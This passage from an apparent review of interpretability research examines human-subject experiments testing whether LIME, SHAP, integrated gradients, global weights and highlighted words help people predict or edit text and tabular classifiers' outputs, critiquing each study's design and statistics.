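Ribeiro and colleagues' results also vary in ways that are hard to explain except by small samples. After a second LIME explanation, the students' precision rose by 22 points on income records and fell by 25 points on rearrest records. If the students were divided evenly, each figure comes from about 13 people answering ten questions each, minus the questions they skipped. The students saw only one or two explained records, so the results also depend heavily on which records those were.

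The same students tried a model that answers questions about a picture, using two pictures, five possible answers and explanations that marked words in the question. With anchors, their precision was 93.0% and 98.9% on the two pictures, but they answered only about 30% of the questions. With LIME, they answered 71.5% and 54.2%, with precision of 57.5% and 76.3%. If they had guessed at random among the five answers instead of skipping, they would have been right more often with LIME (roughly 47% and 51%) than with anchors (43% and 42%) on both pictures.

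### What people concluded from SHAP values

SHAP values have the same coverage problem as LIME's weights, because each set explains the prediction for a single record. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied how people without technical training generalise from SHAP values. Participants acted as private lenders. A random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven columns of a loan application.

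Participants saw 16 loan applications in a spreadsheet-like table. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, blue cells marked those that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger SHAP values. Hovering over a cell showed the number. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load another 16 applications, or enter an invented borrower and see the prediction.

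Chromik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with 40 people from a university mailing list, supervised by a moderator over video call, and once with 107 people online. Participants explored the table for up to ten minutes, wrote a short account of how the model worked, and then answered eight test questions. Six questions described a borrower and asked which of five bands the predicted risk fell into, such as 0–20%. The other two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. Both groups did significantly better than chance but got about two thirds of the questions wrong.

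Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest why the test was hard. They scanned the colours for patterns that ran through a whole column and tried to explain any exceptions they noticed. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, thought this made no sense, and missed that gender also had an effect. Some expected the effect of dependants to rise or fall steadily with their number, and called the model illogical when it didn't. The participants could follow the explanation for one borrower but found it difficult to judge whether that borrower was typical.

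This difficulty arises because a feature's SHAP value depends on the rest of the record. Two self-employed applicants can have different colours in the same column because one lives in a city and the other in the country. The display shows that the values differ, but it has no column for the combination of features that causes the difference. All six participants realised that features interacted but often over- or underestimated how much the interactions mattered.

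### Felt understanding before and after the test

Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the features the model used, 4 meant they understood the features' relative importance, and 7 meant they also understood the effects of particular values and possible interactions.

| Average rating | Moderated (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
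| After predictions without SHAP values | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Chromik and colleagues interpret the decline as an illusion of explanatory depth, psychologists' term for people's tendency to overrate how well they understand something complicated until they have to explain it. In the moderated group, ratings fell when participants had to write their account. The online group, who spent less time on every stage, remained confident. Taking the test did not significantly lower ratings in either group, but seeing the scores lowered them. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the SHAP values.

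The ratings show that people were overconfident, but they are weaker evidence that SHAP caused the overconfidence. The online participants already rated themselves 4.33 after seeing only borrowers and predictions. SHAP values raised that rating by 0.42 points, and the test results then lowered it by about a full point. People who had never seen a SHAP value might have lowered their ratings by a similar amount after learning that they had failed most of a test. The test was also demanding relative to the rating scale. A participant who correctly believed that credit history matters most could justify a rating of 4 and still be unable to say whether a borrower's risk was 29% or 45%.

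Chromik and colleagues had no control group that studied the same borrowers and predictions without SHAP values and then took the same test. The online participants started without SHAP values, but at that point they only rated their understanding and made no predictions. Their above-chance scores could have come from the SHAP values, the predictions in the table, trying out invented borrowers, or ordinary beliefs about who repays loans. Hase and Bansal did not test SHAP, so neither experiment isolates its effect on people's ability to predict a model.

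### Learning one explanation for a whole model

Chromik and colleagues' participants had to work out general patterns from scores that changed with every borrower. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, removed that step by giving people a single explanation of the whole model. They trained a small neural network to classify wines by quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six attributes for each. They then fitted a logistic regression and a decision tree to imitate each network.

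Participants in the weights group saw the logistic regression as a list of factors, one for each attribute. They had to multiply each attribute's value by its factor, then add up the results and a constant. A positive total meant "Type 2" and a negative total "Type 1". The rules group saw the decision tree, a sequence of up to three questions, such as whether alcohol is above 11%. A third group saw either the weights or the tree, chosen at random in each trial. The neutral labels "Type 1" and "Type 2" made it hard to succeed just by knowing which mushrooms are poisonous.

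The main experiment had 340 online participants. Each made 40 predictions, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others, and learned the network's actual output after every prediction. The items were split evenly between the two types. Rawshan and colleagues chose them so that the explanations agreed with the network 90% of the time, so a participant who followed a visible explanation perfectly would have scored 90%.

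The rules group was right 78.7% of the time on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine when it could see the tree, and 63.9% on both when the tree was hidden. The weights group's accuracy did not drop significantly on either dataset when its explanations were hidden. The weights group was more accurate than the rules group on wine with explanations hidden (72.3% vs. 63.9%), but less accurate on mushrooms with explanations visible (65.6% vs. 78.7%).

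The trials with visible explanations mostly test whether people can read and apply the display, since anyone who follows the branches of a tree arrives at its answer. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules did better on mushrooms because the tree was slightly smaller and the attributes were related to the output in less linear ways. A weight has to push the output in the same direction over an attribute's whole range, whereas a tree can treat small and large mushrooms alike and medium ones differently. However, theweights and the tree each agreed with the network on 90% of the test items, so much of the weights group's lower score must come from the difficulty of using the weights.

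The trials with hidden explanations come closer to testing whether people learned anything about the network. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people find weights easier to internalise and trees harder to recall. That fits the results, but no group practised with feedback without ever seeing an explanation, so the scores on hidden wine trials, 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with the tree, can't show whether the weights helped or the tree got in the way. Such a group might have scored 60%, which would mean the weights taught people something useful. It might equally have scored 72%, which would mean the weights added nothing and the tree got in the way, perhaps because people concentrated on remembering it instead of learning from the feedback.

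### Two ways of using the weights

Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud while they used the explanations. Those who saw weights predicted the network's output in two main ways. Some multiplied the larger weights by the attribute values and estimated whether the total was above zero. Others instead looked at the bar beside each attribute, which showed whether its value was high or low for that dataset, and combined this with a rough memory of which attributes mattered most and in which direction.

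An invented wine with three attributes illustrates both. The bars are for the ranges that participants saw, for example 9.3% to 12% for alcohol.

| Attribute | Factor | Value | Factor × value | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | +20 | 11.4 | +228 | high |
| Vinegar taint | −60 | 0.60 | −36 | fairly high |
| Sulphates | +40 | 0.60 | +24 | low |
| Constant | | | −211 | |
| Total | | | +5 | |

The total is positive, so the answer is "Type 2". A person who calculates but rounds the alcohol down to 11 gets 220 instead of 228, so their total is −3 and they answer "Type 1". The rounding error is small, but it changes the answer because large terms of opposite sign nearly cancel. One student in the think-aloud study complained that totals near zero were hard to judge. A person who looks at the bars instead of calculating sees that alcohol is high, remembers that alcohol counts strongly towards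 "Type 2", and answers correctly in less time.

That shortcut fails when the main attribute is misleading. Suppose another wine has 10.3% alcohol, a vinegar taint of 0.35 and sulphates of 0.80. Its alcohol is below the middle of the range, which suggests "Type 1". But its low vinegar taint and high sulphates outweigh this, and the exact total is 206 − 21 + 32 − 211 = +6, which means "Type 2".

Judging by the bars may also explain why the weights group did about as well when the factors were hidden. People need only the direction and rough importance of each attribute, which they can remember after a few trials and correct as they get feedback. People using a tree from memory have to recall which attribute comes next and its threshold. One student remembered a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72.

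Rawshan and colleagues estimated how well each strategy worked by simulating a participant with imperfect memory who trades accuracy against time. They adjusted three settings to fit each real participant's answers. In the simulation, judging by the bars was right on 73.3% of wine trials, compared with 48.1% for approximate calculation. On mushroom trials, calculation did better, at 62.7% compared with 52.8% for the bars. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder.

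These are properties of the simulation, since nobody recorded which strategy the 340 participants used in each trial. The simulation closely reproduced the groups' average accuracies, with a correlation of 0.91, but it had been fitted to the same participants' answers, and a simulation with different strategies might fit equally well. It is also unclear to what extent people would have found the shortcut unaided, because the tutorial for the weights suggested focusing on attributes that usually make large contributions and noted that a very high or low bar could decide the outcome.

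### Changing the network's output

In the second half of the experiment, participants saw an item with the network's output and had to flip that output by changing one attribute as little as possible, without feedback. This is the original form of counterfactual simulation. On wine, the weights group succeeded in 43.6% of trials and the rules group in 26.8%. On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

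Weights make this task straightforward. The total for the wine in the table is +5 and the factor for alcohol is 20, so lowering the alcohol by a little more than 5/20, or 0.25 percentage points, makes the total negative. A tree is even more direct because it gives the threshold. If the tree splits at 11% alcohol, a participant can lower the wine's alcohol from 11.4% to 10.9%.

Both calculations find the point where the explanation's prediction changes, but the network's prediction may change somewhere else. An explanation can match the network on 90% of items and still put the boundary in slightly the wrong place. That error hardly matters for most predictions, but it is enough to make an edit that stops just past the boundary fail. In Rawshan and colleagues' simulation, edits that crossed one of the tree's thresholds on wine flipped the tree's prediction 61% of the time but the network's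 only 33%. Larger edits succeeded more often.

The real participants in the rules group made smaller changes than the others, probably because they were aiming for specific thresholds. Some of the weights group's 17-point advantage may therefore come from larger edits rather than a better understanding of the network. Many participants in the think-aloud study also reused a change that had seemed to work before. In the simulation, this habit accounts for about 43% of the rules group's edits and is the least accurate strategy.

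Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are inherently harder than forward ones. The lower percentages alone are not enough to support this, because a random guess between two outputs is right half the time, while a random edit to one attribute may flip the output much less often.

The results for weights may not carry over to LIME or SHAP, even though the displays look similar. The factor for alcohol was the same for every wine, so participants could practise with it and correct their impression of it over 40 trials, whereas LIME and SHAP scores change from record to record. Rawshan and colleagues also excluded a further 300 people who failed a short comprehension check, so even the results for fixed weights come from unusually attentive participants.

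## Guessing a text classifier's label with highlighted words in view

In Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, trials with a visible explanation mostly tested whether people could read the display. Two earlier experiments on text consisted entirely of such trials. Participants guessed a classifier's label while looking at the words picked out by an attribution method, and they usually guessed right. In one of these experiments, accuracy on film reviews was 33 percentage points higher with LIME's words than with randomly chosen words. Hase and Bansal found that LIME improved accuracy on film reviews by only about one point when participants predicted outputs for texts other than the ones explained.

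### Whole texts with highlights

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) used two small neural networks with 512 hidden units each. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative and was right on 83.2% of test reviews. The other sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, the task Ribeiro and colleagues had used to demonstrate LIME, and was right on 93.9%.

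Crowd workers saw a whole text with ten or twenty words highlighted and guessed the label the network had predicted. The highlighted words came from LIME, from a gradient method, or from word omission, which deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. As a baseline, some texts had random words highlighted. Five workers judged each item, giving 8,100 judgements on reviews and 7,200 on posts.

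The instructions warned workers that the network could be wrong, and Nguyen deliberately included many of its errors. The network was right on 62% of the reviews in the test and 69% of the posts, so a worker who always chose the true label would have correctly guessed the network's label at those same rates.

| Highlighted words | Reviews, all | Reviews, network right | Reviews, network wrong | Posts, all |
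|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2% | 57% | 45% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8% | 82% | 76% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 89% | 80% | 76.1% |
| Word omission | 86.8% | 91% | 80% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 85.1% | 89% | 79% | 79.0% |

The column for the network's errors is the most informative. On those reviews, the network's label is the opposite of what the text suggests. Workers who saw the words LIME highlighted still guessed the network's label correctly about 80% of the time, which they cannot have done by judging the reviews for themselves.

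Workers shown random highlights matched the network on only 57% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. This is oddly low, because anyone who read those reviews should have recognised the sentiment far more often. The workers were probably answering from the highlights and barely reading the rest. The task design encouraged this, because one item in five was a check question with an obvious answer, such as a review with only words like "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted. Random highlights may therefore have misled people, and Nguyen did not test a group that read the reviews without highlights. The 33-point gap between LIME and random highlights probably overstates how much LIME helps compared with the review alone, but LIME's 85.1% is still well above the 62% that a perfect judge of sentiment would have scored.

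Workers barely noticed the difference in their own performance. Their average confidence on reviews was 3.40 with random words and 3.67 with the better version of LIME, on a five-point scale.

In a further test, Nguyen replaced some of the gradient method's top ten words with random ones. People's accuracy on reviews fell from about 86% with no replacements to 76% with four and 65% with eight. Even two of the method's original words apparently helped people a lot in guessing the label.

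### Agreement with automatic scores

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often score explanations automatically. One of Nguyen's scores is the percentage of a text's words that a program must delete, starting with the top-ranked ones, before the label changes. For the review network, the average was 68% when the words were ranked randomly, 20% with 500-copy LIME, and between 6% and 7% with the three strongest methods. Ranking the methods by the workers' accuracy gives nearly the same order.

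The agreement was much weaker for individual explanations. A second score measures the average fall in the label's probability as a program removes the top ten words. On reviews, its rank correlation with the share of workers who guessed right ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on whether the network's output was a true or false positive or negative. On newsgroup posts, the correlation was −0.16 for one of these four groups, so workers tended to guess slightly less accurately from explanations with better automatic scores. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, which seems to overstate them. The deletion score, the network's confidence and the type of outcome together accounted for only 18% of the variation in workers' accuracy on reviews.

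### Selected words without the text

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats an explanation as a message of a few words from the text. A "layperson", either a human or a simple model, sees only this message and must guess the classifier's label. The score is the share of inputs on which the guess matches that label.

The classifiers were recurrent neural networks with attention, a set of weights that controls how much each word contributes to the output. One labelled film reviews from IMDB with 91.8% accuracy. The other predicted whether the first of two sentences implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, with 78.3% accuracy.

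For each task, two human annotators judged 200 inputs. They saw the selected words as a shuffled cloud, with five words from each review, or four from the first sentence of a pair alongside the full second sentence. The table compares four ways of choosing words for the same classifiers. "Erasure" repeatedly blanks out the word with the most attention and reruns the classifier. The "jointly trained" selector is a network trained alongside a simple model that guesses the label from the words the network chooses. It chose fewer than three words on average.

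| Selection method | Reviews: matched classifier | Pairs: matched classifier | Pairs: matched true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.5% | 65.75% | 76.75% |
| Erasure | 89.25% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Highest attention | 89.25% | 72.0% | 82.75% |
| Jointly trained | 96.75% | 58.0% | 70.0% |

Five words seem to be enough to convey the label of most film reviews. The results for sentence pairs are less impressive than they look, because with every method the annotators matched the true answer more often than the classifier's answer. This suggests that they were solving the problem themselves from the sentence they could see. Treviso and Martins also found that a simple model could match the classifier about 74% of the time from the second sentence alone. They did not test people with random words as a baseline, and they had only two annotators per task, which is too few to settle small differences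 between methods.

These were modest classifiers even in 2020, but the result on reviews carries over to BERT, a larger pretrained language model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, showed workers between 5 and 40 words of a text, with dots in place of the rest, and asked for the text's label. BERT had classified all the texts in the main experiment correctly, so the true label was also its output. On film reviews, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 82.3, against 42.9 for random words. ("I don't know" counted as a failure, so random words could score below 50.)

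LIME scored only 39.0, although it had been close to the best in Nguyen's test. Lu and colleagues suspect that the low score comes from the way language models represent words as vectors. The number of altered copies could also matter, since Lu's team ran the methods on default settings and Nguyen had found that LIME did worse with fewer copies.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with reviews that BERT had misclassified. Given the five words with the most attention, workers found the true label for 15 of 100 reviews, compared with 66 of 100 in the main experiment. Lu and colleagues conclude that BERT had failed to pick out the right words. But in a simulation test, BERT's wrong label would be the correct answer, and the words may have led workers to choose it. The published figures don't show how often that happened, because they count wrong guesses and "I don't know" answers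 together.

### One review, and what its highlights leave out

High scores in these tests show that people can guess the classifier's label from the highlighted words, but readers may learn little else from those words. For example, one film review in Nguyen's study begins by calling Steve Martin "one of the funniest men alive" and says he can be hilarious, then complains that this film has none of that humor. The review is negative, but the network classified it as positive, and the explanation highlights "funniest" and "hilarious". A worker who sees those two words guesses "positive" and so correctly predicts the network's label.

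Now suppose the same worker has to predict the network's output for a new sentence, "Hilarious trailer, disappointing film", with nothing highlighted. They know that "hilarious" counts towards "positive", which they would have assumed anyway, but they need to know whether it outweighs "disappointing". The highlights gave no weights and marked only words that supported the predicted label. In the Steve Martin review, "disappointment" was among the strongest words against that label, so the display didn't show how it compared with "hilarious".

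A method could score well without examining how the network works. A program could look up the network's output, then use a dictionary of emotional words to highlight the review's positive words if the output is "positive" and its negative words if it is "negative". For the Steve Martin review, it would mark "funniest" and "hilarious", exactly as the real explanation did. If the output had been "negative", it would have marked "disappointment". Workers would probably recover the output almost every time, including when the network was wrong, because the highlights leak the label. The highlights would look like a good explanation, but the program would produce the same ones for any classifier that gave the review the same label, so they can't contain information about how this one works.

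*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a real program much like this. It needs only the classifier's predicted label and chooses words by their statistical association with that label. Its selections still passed an automatic check meant to detect explanations of this kind.

The signal also doesn't have to make sense to people. Pruthi and colleagues' position code, for example, marks the first word for one class and the second for the other. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when an input fully determines its class, a selector can encode the class in its choice of at most one feature.

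To guard against this, Treviso and Martins barred their jointly trained selector from using common function words, and by the end of training let it see the classifier's answer only 20% of the time. The selector still seems to have developed something like a code. On sentence pairs, the model trained with it recovered 93.5% of the classifier's labels from the selected words, while human annotators recovered 58.0% and said they were unsure on about two thirds of the items. With the erasure method, the model and the humans did almost equally well, at 73.5% and 72.5%.

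Humans could easily read the selector's messages on film reviews because they consisted of words like "great" and "excellent", but the vocabulary was narrow. Treviso and Martins report the entropy of the chosen words, a measure of their variety. If they calculated it in bits, as seems likely, the selector's choices were about as varied as even picks from 66 words, compared with about 680 for erasure. When they gave the selector the answer every time, the equivalent vocabulary shrank to 13 words and the model's success rate rose to 99.9%.

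As a safeguard, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) proposes checking the words that a method leaves out. The position code would fail this check, because nearly all the evidence for the label would still be in the remaining text. Treviso and Martins object that satisfying the check makes explanations longer and harder to take in. The check would also do little to catch the dictionary program, because the words the program highlights include most of the obvious evidence for the label.

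### The value of legible highlights

People who use a text classifier at work often see its label and the highlighted words together, so they don't have to guess the label. Treviso and Martins argue that the main practical goal of an explanation is to communicate with a human user, and that most other evaluations sidestep this goal. On this view, it isn't a flaw if the words convey the label. An editor who sees "positive" next to "funniest" and "hilarious" doesn't need to be able to predict the network's next output to read the text around those words and discover that the reviewer was praising the actor, not the film.

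This seems a fair defence of the highlights, though not of using the guessing score to measure their quality. The editor benefits only if the marked words are the ones that influenced the network's prediction, and the dictionary program would get an excellent score without meeting that condition.

Conversely, an informative explanation can fail the test. For another review that the network wrongly called positive, the omission method marked words including "unhappy", "quentin", "fiction" and "clint". The network had learned from its training data to associate the two names with praise. Most workers guessed "negative", so the explanation failed the test, even though it contained information that readers could not have guessed and that would help them predict the network's output for other reviews containing either name. Nguyen suggests adding influential training documents, or a chart of how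 often each word occurs in each class, to make such an explanation easier to understand without changing the information it gives about the network.

### When the highlights disappear

Pruthi and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that their position code, which uses tenths of a text instead of single words, would get a perfect score in Treviso and Martins' game. The game shuffles the words, although a code based on which words appear would still work. The position code fails when explanations are withheld at test time. After training on 1,000 reviews without explanations, one of their artificial students agreed with a BERT film-review classifier on 91.5% of new reviews. Its agreement was 91.3% when trained with LIME, 93.9% with attention and 82.8% with the position code.

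In a similar test, 30 crowd workers in three groups each saw 60 film reviews. They studied 40 with an explanation of BERT's output, then guessed the output for the other 20 without one. BERT was wrong on half of the reviews. Workers who had studied random highlights were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. Scores varied widely within each group, so this is not evidence that real attributions did harm, but the large advantage over random words in Nguyen's experiment did not appear here. *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, which also withheld highlights during its test, found no attribution method that clearly helped people predict a classifier's output.

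## Predicting a detector of fake hotel reviews

People can guess most of an accurate sentiment classifier's outputs without knowing how it works, because they can tell a favourable film review from a hostile one themselves. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by using classifiers that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, a task that people do badly. Participants could also rewrite each review and see how the classifier's output changed, which gave them far more experience of the model than the 16 fixed examples in Hase and Bansal's forward test. Highlighting words in the reviews did not reliably improve participants' guesses, but one group learned how to change the output.

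### Reviews that people cannot judge for themselves

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) created the original set of reviews for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They paid crowd workers a dollar each to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write the favourable fake review their boss wanted. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and covered the same 20 Chicago hotels. Arora and colleagues used a later version with 1,600 reviews, half of them fake.

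Three students who judged 160 of the original reviews were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time, and only the first did reliably better than guessing. Arora and colleagues give human accuracy as about 60%, slightly above the students' average of 57.3%. Lai and Tan found in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) that crowd workers without help were right 51.1% of the time.

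Classifiers do much better because they use patterns in word choice that readers overlook. In one of Ott and colleagues' linear classifiers, "Chicago", "my", "husband" and "vacation" were among the strongest signs of a fake review, and "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small" were among the strongest signs of a genuine one. Few readers would treat the city's name as evidence of fraud. Someone who has never stayed at a hotel can easily make up who they travelled with and why, but has more trouble making up the layout of the room.

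Arora and colleagues trained two classifiers. The first was a logistic regression, which adds up fixed weights for the words in a review, and it was right on 87.8% of test reviews. The second was BERT, which was right on 89.8%. If a participant ignores BERT and judges the reviews with 60% accuracy, and their mistakes are unrelated to BERT's, they will still predict its output correctly about 58% of the time. They will match it when both are right (0.60 × 0.898, or 54% of the time) and when both are wrong (0.40 × 0.102, or 4%). A participant who has learned something useful about the classifier should do better than 58%.

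### Guessing first, then editing

The experiment had 173 crowd workers in seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the logistic regression, one without highlights and one with highlights based on the model's own weights. The other five worked with BERT. One saw no highlights, one saw highlights from LIME, and one saw highlights from integrated gradients. The last two saw highlights from a simple model trained to copy BERT, and one of these also saw a list of cue words.

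Each worker went through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. On a training review, the worker first guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake. The screen then showed the classifier's label and its confidence (the probability it gave to that label) and highlighted the important words. The worker had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the confidence, ideally enough to flip the label. The label, confidence and highlights updated within a few seconds of each edit.

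Test reviews worked the same way, except that the highlights never appeared. One test review followed every two training reviews. Workers received 20 dollars, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flipped label.

In one training example, a reviewer wrote "My family and I stayed here for a weekend trip" and complained that the room was dusty. The classifier labelled this review fake, and the highlights suggested that "My" and "family" counted towards that label. A worker could test this immediately by changing "My family and I" to "We". The rules allowed this kind of edit but prohibited any that altered the guest's experience, such as adding that the staff were unfriendly. Arora and colleagues checked the edits by hand and rejected work that broke the rules.

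Workers always guessed before they saw the highlights, so they couldn't read the answer off the screen, as participants in Nguyen's experiment probably did. To benefit from the highlights, they had to apply what they had learned from earlier reviews. They had plenty of chances to learn, since they made an average of 7.5 edits per review and so saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts.

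### How integrated gradients scores a word

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to fix a problem with plain gradients, which can be zero even for an important feature. Suppose a model's output equals its single input x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. A plain gradient method would therefore give x a score of zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

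Integrated gradients instead measures the gradient at many points on the way to the input:

1. Choose a baseline that stands for the absence of any information, such as x = 0.
2. Move from the baseline to the real input in a straight line, in small equal steps, and compute the gradient at each step.
3. Average those gradients for each feature.
4. Multiply the average by the distance that the feature moved.

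With four steps from 0 to 2, measured at their midpoints, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, much as SHAP values do. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference.

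A word has no natural halfway point, so for text the path runs through the list of numbers that BERT uses to represent each word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all these numbers to zero for the baseline. No real text corresponds to that baseline, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small numbers, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for a word that carries no information. Adding up the scores of a word's numbers then gives a single score for the word.

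A word with a low score is not always safe to ignore. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. The first input is smaller all along the straight path from the baseline to the actual values, so it gets the whole score of 1 and the second gets 0. Yet setting the second input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values would give each input a half, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. A person editing a review needs to know what will happen if they remove a word, and neither set of scores measures that directly.

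The original paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness from four different sets of conditions. The proofs don't address whether people can use the scores.

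### A linear model that imitates BERT

Arora and colleagues also tried an explanation that gives a word the same weight in every review, unlike LIME and integrated gradients. BERT has no such weights, so they trained a linear model to imitate it.

They downloaded another 13,700 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, recorded how BERT classified each one, and trained the linear model on those labels. They did not need to know which reviews were really fake, because the linear model only had to reproduce BERT's labels. The trained model had one weight per word and matched BERT's labels on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews.

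That figure may overstate how well the imitator matches BERT. Arora and colleagues seem to have measured agreement on the same reviews they used for training, so it could be lower on new reviews. TripAdvisor reviews are also presumably mostly genuine. If BERT labelled most of them genuine, a model that always answered "genuine" would often agree with it.

One group of participants saw each training review with its words highlighted according to the imitator's weights. Another group saw the same highlights plus the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake". Arora and colleagues call these 40 words global cues because they describe the model's behaviour across all reviews, so the list is not a feature attribution.

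### The guesses

The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, the estimated difference from the group without highlights, and how much more participants lowered the classifier's confidence in the test phase than that group did. The last two columns are in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The estimated differences do not exactly match the gaps between the percentages because they come from a regression that adjusts for which of five sets of test reviews each participant received.

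| Classifier and highlights | Correct guesses | Difference from control | Extra fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none (control) | 53.1% | | |
| Logistic regression, its own weights | 54.5% | +2.3 (−2.1 to 6.7) | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| BERT, none (control) | 57.1% | | |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
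| BERT, imitator's weights | 60.5% | +3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT, imitator's weights and cue words | 55.7% | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

No group predicted its classifier reliably better than its control group did. A participant who ignored the classifier and judged the reviews with 60% accuracy could score about 58%, and most of the scores were no higher than that. Participants who saw the imitator's weights scored highest, at 60.5%, but those who saw the same weights with the cue words scored 55.7%. This difference is more likely due to chance than to the list of cue words distracting participants.

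Arora and colleagues call this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, such as Hase and Bansal's failure to find a clear benefit from LIME on film reviews. They give two good reasons. Participants could test their ideas on the classifier as they went along, and one of the two classifiers was about as simple as a text classifier can be. The weights of a logistic regression also describe exactly how it works, so the participants' failure to predict it cannot be due to an unfaithful explanation.

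The result does not rule out a modest benefit. The interval for the imitator's weights includes a gain of almost 9 points. The percentages also combine guesses on training and test reviews, including each participant's first guess, made before seeing any highlights. If highlights had raised accuracy steadily, from no gain on the first review to 10 points on the last, the combined gain would be only 5 points. The regression also does not seem to account for some participants being better guessers than others. If it does not, the true intervals may be somewhat wider.

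An experiment with larger groups, of 80 crowd workers each, suggests that a small benefit is possible. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained workers on ten of these hotel reviews, highlighted with the weights of a linear classifier. The workers then judged 20 new reviews without help and got about 60% right, slightly more than workers without training. The improvement was statistically significant when the training reviews were chosen at random, but not when they were chosen by either of two more careful methods.

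Although these workers were trying to spot fakes rather than predict the classifier, it was right on 86.3% of reviews, so anyone who had learned to reproduce its outputs would have scored far above 60%. When Lai and colleagues asked students to think aloud, one student recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 students who had seen highlighted examples were confused about why the classifier treated those words as it did.

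### The edits

The editing results are less uniform. In the test phase, participants who had studied the imitator's weights and the cue words lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the control group. The estimated difference from the regression is 14.3 points, and its interval is so far from zero that chance is unlikely to explain the result, even with the number of comparisons made. These participants also flipped BERT's label on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the control group. LIME and integrated gradients gave no reliable gain in the test phase.

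Arora and colleagues overstate the evidence for two smaller gains. They write that the logistic regression's weights helped participants lower that model's confidence by 3.0 points more in the test phase, a gain significant at the .05 level. In their table, the gain is 2.9 points, its interval includes zero, and it is marked significant only at the .1 level. They also write that the imitator's weights helped participants lower BERT's confidence in the test phase, but without the cue words this gain is significant only at the .1 level.

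The list of cue words therefore seems to account for much of the effect. Participants given the list lowered BERT's confidence by about 9 points more than those who saw only the imitator's highlights. If that comparison is as precise as the others, its interval runs from roughly 4 to 15 points.

The methods differed in the training phase, when participants could see the highlights while editing. Integrated gradients gave a gain of 6.7 points (0.7 to 12.6), which disappeared once the highlights were removed. LIME made no difference even in training, although participants followed its highlights and made 67% of their first word substitutions on the top fifth of highlighted words. Edits to LIME's words contributed less to the fall in confidence than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitator, apparently because LIME's words had less influence on BERT.

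### Why influencing a model can be easier than predicting it

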